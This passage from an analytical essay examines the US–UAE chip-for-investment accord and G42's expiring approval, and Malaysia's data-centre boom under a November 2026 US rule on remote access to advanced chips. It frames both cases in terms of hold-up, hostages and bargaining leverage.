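| Now | 6.0 | None |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 6.6 |

The party could pledge nothing at first, but it has to commit to the later pledges before year five, because afterwards it may prefer to break the deal. The best hostage rises in value for the same reason that the gain from breaking the deal grows. A right to earn shares in the host's data-centre company has this advantage, because the shares might rise in a chip shortage, while a fixed cash deposit would not.

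| Remedy | If the breach gain outgrows the benefit | If one side may no longer need the other | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that adjust | Helps if an index tracks the value | Little help | Strategic value has no market price |
| Shorter commitments | Helps if the review comes early enough | Little help | Reopens the bargain after the host has built |
| Cap on exposure | Helps | Helps | Smaller or costlier project |
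| Growing hostage | Helps | Helps | The holder may be tempted to seize it |

Adjustable terms suit a gradual rise in commercial value, which both sides can observe. They offer little protection if the exporting state suddenly gains a technical lead, because a better price will not keep a state in the deal once it no longer needs its partner. The host can better protect itself against that risk by limiting how much it has at stake at any time. It can also ask for a hostage, meaning something valuable that the exporting state would forfeit by breaking the deal, while that state still wants something from it.

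## Judging two cases: the UAE and Malaysia

The UAE negotiated a deal to exchange chips for investment, while Malaysia became one of Asia's main data-centre hubs without such a deal. In the summer of 2025, the UAE needed an American licence for every advanced chip it imported, while most buyers in Malaysia needed none. By late November 2026, the two countries' licensing requirements had reversed.

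| | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| American promise of chips | Up to 500,000 a year | None |
| Licence needed in mid-2025 | Yes | Only for Chinese-owned buyers |
| Licence needed in December 2026 | Not for approved buyers | Yes, except for American-owned buyers |
| Next deadline | 6 April 2027, for G42 and its cloud company Core42 | 17 February 2027, for data centres serving Chinese companies |

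### What the UAE agreed to

Under the accord of May 2025, the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE. According to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a fifth of them would go to G42, and the UAE would match the shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. The United States had earlier considered limiting the UAE to about 100,000 chips a year. Some American officials thought the United States had received too little in return for the increase, particularly on China.

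The accord centres on a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with American partners including OpenAI and Oracle. The campus should eventually draw 5 gigawatts, with the first 250 megawatts due in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

The investment promise was hard to measure. The Star describes it as matching the chips shipped, but Middle East AI News describes it as matching the UAE's own spending on AI infrastructure in the region. Even under The Star's description, the amount depends on whether only the chips count or the complete racks do. At $55,000 each, 500,000 GPUs cost $27.5 billion, while complete racks containing them would cost about $63 billion on Bernstein's June estimate. The UAE also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but by October 2025 it had not broken this sum down by project, so an outsider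 could hardly tell which investments were new.

### A year of waiting

BIS issued the first licences in October 2025, five months after the accord. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but none for G42. An American official told reporters that approval had followed concrete Emirati plans to invest the same amount. The Star's other sources expected later licences to depend partly on how those plans progressed.

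This looks more like a dispute over who should perform first than a hold-up. The UAE had already agreed to match the shipments, and Washington would have had the same reason to insist on this before construction began. But the announced terms didn't say which side had to perform first, so American officials could choose the order that suited them. G42 bore most of the risk because it was building the campus and had no date for its own chips.

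G42 had also given up much of its Chinese alternative. It promised to end its ties with Huawei to win its partnership with Microsoft, and in 2024 it sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. But the stakes went to another fund under the same Emirati official, the country's national security adviser, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. Huawei also had little to offer, since in 2025 it was proposing a few thousand older-model chips and remote access to better ones in China.

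In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of the 100,000 chips G42 expected each year. Humain had the same ceiling and similar security and reporting conditions. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the accord reached the country in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced it.

### War damage

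By then the region was at war. Iran had aimed some of its earliest attacks at data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in late July, when Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened further attacks on the Abu Dhabi campus in a video. Satellite images suggested that construction there was continuing, though probably more slowly.

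An analysis in Just Security estimated how the war changed the economics of a Gulf data centre. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. The analysis assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under these assumptions, which it described as conservative, a site in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States.

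Based on Bernstein's June figures for a gigawatt, the higher construction costs would be $1.5 billion and the insurance would be about $240 million a year. The delay would put the UAE four months behind instead of two months ahead, and speed had been one of its main attractions.

In the self-enforcement test, these costs reduce a cloud firm's yearly benefit from staying in the Gulf, because they make a site at home more attractive. They also reduce what the host can demand from its tenants. But the war improved the UAE's position with Washington, because the UAE supported the American campaign against Iran and the US government had a new reason to keep it satisfied.

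### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July BIS lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved buyers. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, treats buyers very differently.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Expiry of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
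| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. A ministry could therefore buy chips for itself but not pass them to an unapproved contractor. Companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

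G42's and Core42's approvals last 270 days from the date the rule took effect. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the two companies must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The binding text is stricter. Both approvals expire automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 might become a U.S. company in time and still need BIS to act.

The rule also doesn't define "US company". The term could depend on where a company is registered or headquartered, or on who owns it. Just Security reports an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, which might not give them a majority.

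A public deadline weakens G42's bargaining position with those investors. If G42 would lose 7 by missing the deadline, a buyer can offer up to 7 less than the shares are worth. The option to apply for a new approval limits this discount, but only if G42 believes Washington would grant one.

How much G42 has at stake depends on its next-best use for the site. The first 250 megawatts would cost about $4.4 billion, based on the earlier figure of $17 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power. If G42 lost its approval, it could still lease the halls to Microsoft or Oracle, whose approvals don't expire. But it could not fill them with its own new chips, and its tenants would know that it had few other customers. G42 would lose far more if Washington cut off the whole country.

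### Who held leverage

| Date | Event | Stronger side | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Accord announced | United States | It controlled chips that the UAE could not get elsewhere, though the UAE had yet to build most of the campus |
| October 2025 | First licences, none for G42 | United States | G42 was building without knowing when its chips would come |
| November 2025 | Approval of 35,000 chips for G42 | United States | Most of G42's expected share still needed approval |
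| May 2026 | First chips arrive | More even | Washington wanted Emirati help against Iran and could not easily recover the chips |
| July 2026 | Approved buyers no longer need licences | UAE | Each shipment no longer gave officials a chance to ask for more |
| Early 2027 | G42's approval nears its end | United States, over G42 | G42's campus is in use and its status depends on BIS |

In May 2025 Washington's strength came mostly from monopoly, and the risk of hold-up grew as the campus did.

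The requirement to become a US company is not itself hold-up, because BIS announced it nine months ahead. It would become hold-up if officials waited until March 2027 and then asked for something else, such as a larger investment, in exchange for renewing the approval. The UAE could reduce that risk by asking BIS now to define "US company" in writing.

### Did Washington give up control for too little?

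A Just Security article argues that the administration gave up control of a valuable strategic asset for little in return. It finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The earlier chips had come with security conditions, but future shipments to approved buyers would not.

Lawfare suggested in 2025 that Washington could require Gulf states to limit their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, or to replace Chinese cloud providers in sensitive services. The UAE's main government services platform, for instance, ran on Tencent's cloud. The July rule contains neither requirement.

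The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military and commercial reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in the war with Iran, its system of export controls and its investments in the United States, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the criticism inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

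The UAE's investments remain within reach of American law, so they serve as a hostage against Emirati misuse of the chips. The UAE's past help in a war is a reason for gratitude, but it does not restrain the country now. The promise of matching investment is a weaker safeguard until someone defines what it must match.

The critics' case is stronger on monitoring than on control. Licences let officials require reports and inspections, and BIS gave up much of that power over approved buyers. But it can still repeal the exemption without notice, and G42's approval expires automatically. Under the rule, approved buyers also remain subject to separate American restrictions on dangerous uses and users.

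Just Security warned in July that the change had removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE, because those limits had been conditions of the licences. In November BIS required a licence for any data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power. This closed most of the gap, but it also changed the UAE's terms again after only four months.

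The July rule makes the arrangement less prone to hold-up in one respect, since BIS expects it to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year.

### Private money and a new Congress

The UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42, bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security reports that the purchase came before the chip approvals of November 2025. MGX later used the venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). After BIS promised MGX favourable treatment, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the export rule.

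None of this proves that the payments bought the approvals, and the military reasons for the approvals were real. But it does make the approvals less durable, because the next administration would not share in the private gains.

MGX has the weakest protection. The law firm Steptoe (2026) points out that BIS did not put MGX on the approved list. The promise of favourable review appears only in the explanation of the rule, so a later administration could drop it without changing any regulation.

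Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Congress could not repeal the July rule without the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. But G42's approval will lapse three months after the new Congress meets unless BIS renews it, so its opponents only have to make officials reluctant to do so. By contrast, officials would have to change the rule to remove Microsoft or OpenAI from the list.

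The UAE can improve its chances by making the deal's benefits easier for the new Congress to see. Having Emirati-funded data centres under construction in several American states would help more than another large pledge.

### Malaysia's boom

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By the end of September, the year's total for data centres and cloud computing was RM123.5 billion, or roughly $31 billion (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That was more than a third of all the investment Malaysia had approved. The sector has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021 (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

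Much of that money is not yet sunk. Malaysia's 117 data-centre projects could eventually draw 23.5 gigawatts, but operating capacity in November 2026 was about 1.4 gigawatts. Industry sources estimated that half of that capacity served the Chinese market. The data halls serving that market would have cost about $10 billion at Bernstein's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt, though Malaysian construction is probably cheaper.

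Chinese companies went to Malaysia because they could not import the best American chips into China. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling remote computing power did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's own subsidiary still needed a licence to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

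Malaysia therefore had a business that depended on American tolerance, which the United States had not promised to continue. In its October 2025 trade agreement with Washington, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. The United States offered tariff terms in return, but no chip quota like the UAE's, so Malaysia's data centres still had no secured supply.

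### The November 2026 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be routes for diversion (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

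A second requirement applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS will decide these applications case by case. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media don't count.

| Owner of the chips in Malaysia | Licence to receive new chips? | Licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold? |
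|---|---|---|
| American company | No, if it meets the reporting rules | Yes |
| Malaysian company | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company | Yes, as before | Yes |

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. They would draw roughly one megawatt, while the Malaysian capacity that serves China is about 700 megawatts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites.

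A data centre that was already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". This threat depends on the host needing replacement chips. It matters most to an operator that is still expanding, and least to one that has filled its halls and expects to close before its chips wear out.

BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it could restrict their exports to the United States or lower their status under the export rules. Malaysia sells the United States much more than computing power, so this threat puts more than its data centres at risk.

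### Share prices and halted loans

The trouble in Malaysia started before the rule, in early November, when the crisis at Nvidia drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rented space in local data centres. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a site in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

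| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–13 | YTL Power, which holds YTL's data-centre business, loses an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion |
| 13 | Bankers say that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres have stopped |
| 16 | BIS releases the rule |
| 17 | Shares in MN Holdings, which supplies the sector, fall by as much as 19.35% during the day |
| 18 | Malaysia tells data centres to comply and asks Washington for clarification |
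| 24 | The United States blacklists Megaspeed and six related companies |

Teoh reported the lending pause three days before the rule came out, so the rule cannot have caused it. Bankers were reacting to the scandal and to the controls they expected, and they thought delays would last up to six months. The share-price fall on 17 November is better evidence of the rule's effect, but EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) gives the largest fall during the day, which overstates the loss if the shares later recovered.

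For Malaysia as a whole, the lending pause was partly useful because money that banks had not lent could not be exposed to hold-up. The pause did not protect the owners of finished halls or operators who had signed long electricity contracts. One investment banker told Teoh that demand was still strong but that a data centre without GPUs had no computing power to sell. A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen".

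### Hold-up or a response to smuggling?

The rule was mainly a security measure. The United States did not ask Malaysia for money when it announced the rule, and Chinese use of American chips through third countries was a real gap in its controls. American concern about Malaysia also predated the rule. In October 2025, the Republican senator Tom Cotton called the country a high-risk point for smuggling, while praising its government for starting to act (Cotton 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted the rules for remote access to match those for physical shipments.

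The earlier test for telling hold-up from an honest excuse also suggests that this was not hold-up. Washington would probably have wanted these limits even if Malaysia had built nothing, because it was concerned about Chinese access to the chips.

Malaysia collected little information, which made a blanket response more likely. It has required permits to send American AI chips out of the country since July 2025, but it did not make data centres disclose their users. Nvidia's limit, which let its partners sell up to 49% of their services to Chinese customers, was no substitute for disclosure. Honest Malaysian operators could not easily distinguish themselves from dishonest ones, so both now need a licence.

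Washington also shared little of the information a country needs to correct a breach. Singapore's authorities said American officials had given them limited information or assistance during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that Malaysia had received no credible evidence or formal request about Speedmatrix, which the United States blacklisted two weeks later.

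The exemption for American firms is harder to judge. It has a security rationale, since an American company faces American penalties if its chips are diverted. It also gives American cloud firms a bargaining advantage over Malaysian landlords. Suppose a hall is worth 12 a year to a tenant serving Chinese customers, 10 to an American cloud firm and 5 to anyone else. Before the rule, the American firm would have lost the hall to the other tenant. If that tenant cannot get a licence, the landlord's next-best offer is 5, and splitting the difference between 5 and 10 equally gives a rent of 7.5. The American firm gains from money the landlord has already sunk into the hall, even if nobody in Washington intended it.

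The exemption also removed some opposition to the rule. American companies with sites in Malaysia would otherwise have had good reason to lobby against it, much as American banks might defend a Gulf campus they had financed. Google alone has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Because their own supply is largely protected, these companies have less reason to defend their Malaysian competitors.

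A negotiated exchange might have served both countries better. Cotton suggested that Washington help Malaysia screen the owners of new data centres, and that chips with anti-smuggling technology clear customs faster. That would have rewarded Malaysian operators for giving Washington the information it lacked. Malaysia could still offer something similar by requiring operators to disclose their customers and asking Washington to approve quickly those that do.

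### Talks in December

Malaysia has mostly complied. It promised to inform all 117 approved projects of their obligations once Washington set them out officially, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the blacklisting, it told operators not to host or serve the seven companies.

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament about a different condition, under which American companies that make chips in Malaysia could export them only to the United States. Anwar was willing to accept this for American firms, but refused to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets. BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't include this condition, so it may be part of the wider trade talks.

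On 6 December Anwar said the talks were continuing and asked two ministers to assess how the restrictions would affect industry. He warned that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that Malaysia was also working with Singapore and seeking a common position among South-East Asian governments. A joint response would give Washington more to lose by treating any one of them badly. The governments may find it hard to stay united, because a neighbour that the rule does not single out, such as the Philippines, could attract some of the data centres that Malaysia loses.

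These talks could still turn a security measure into hold-up if Washington uses Malaysia's half-empty data centres as leverage for unrelated concessions, such as control over where Malaysian factories sell their chips. Asking for customer records and inspections in return for licences would be different, because Washington needs those to prevent smuggling.
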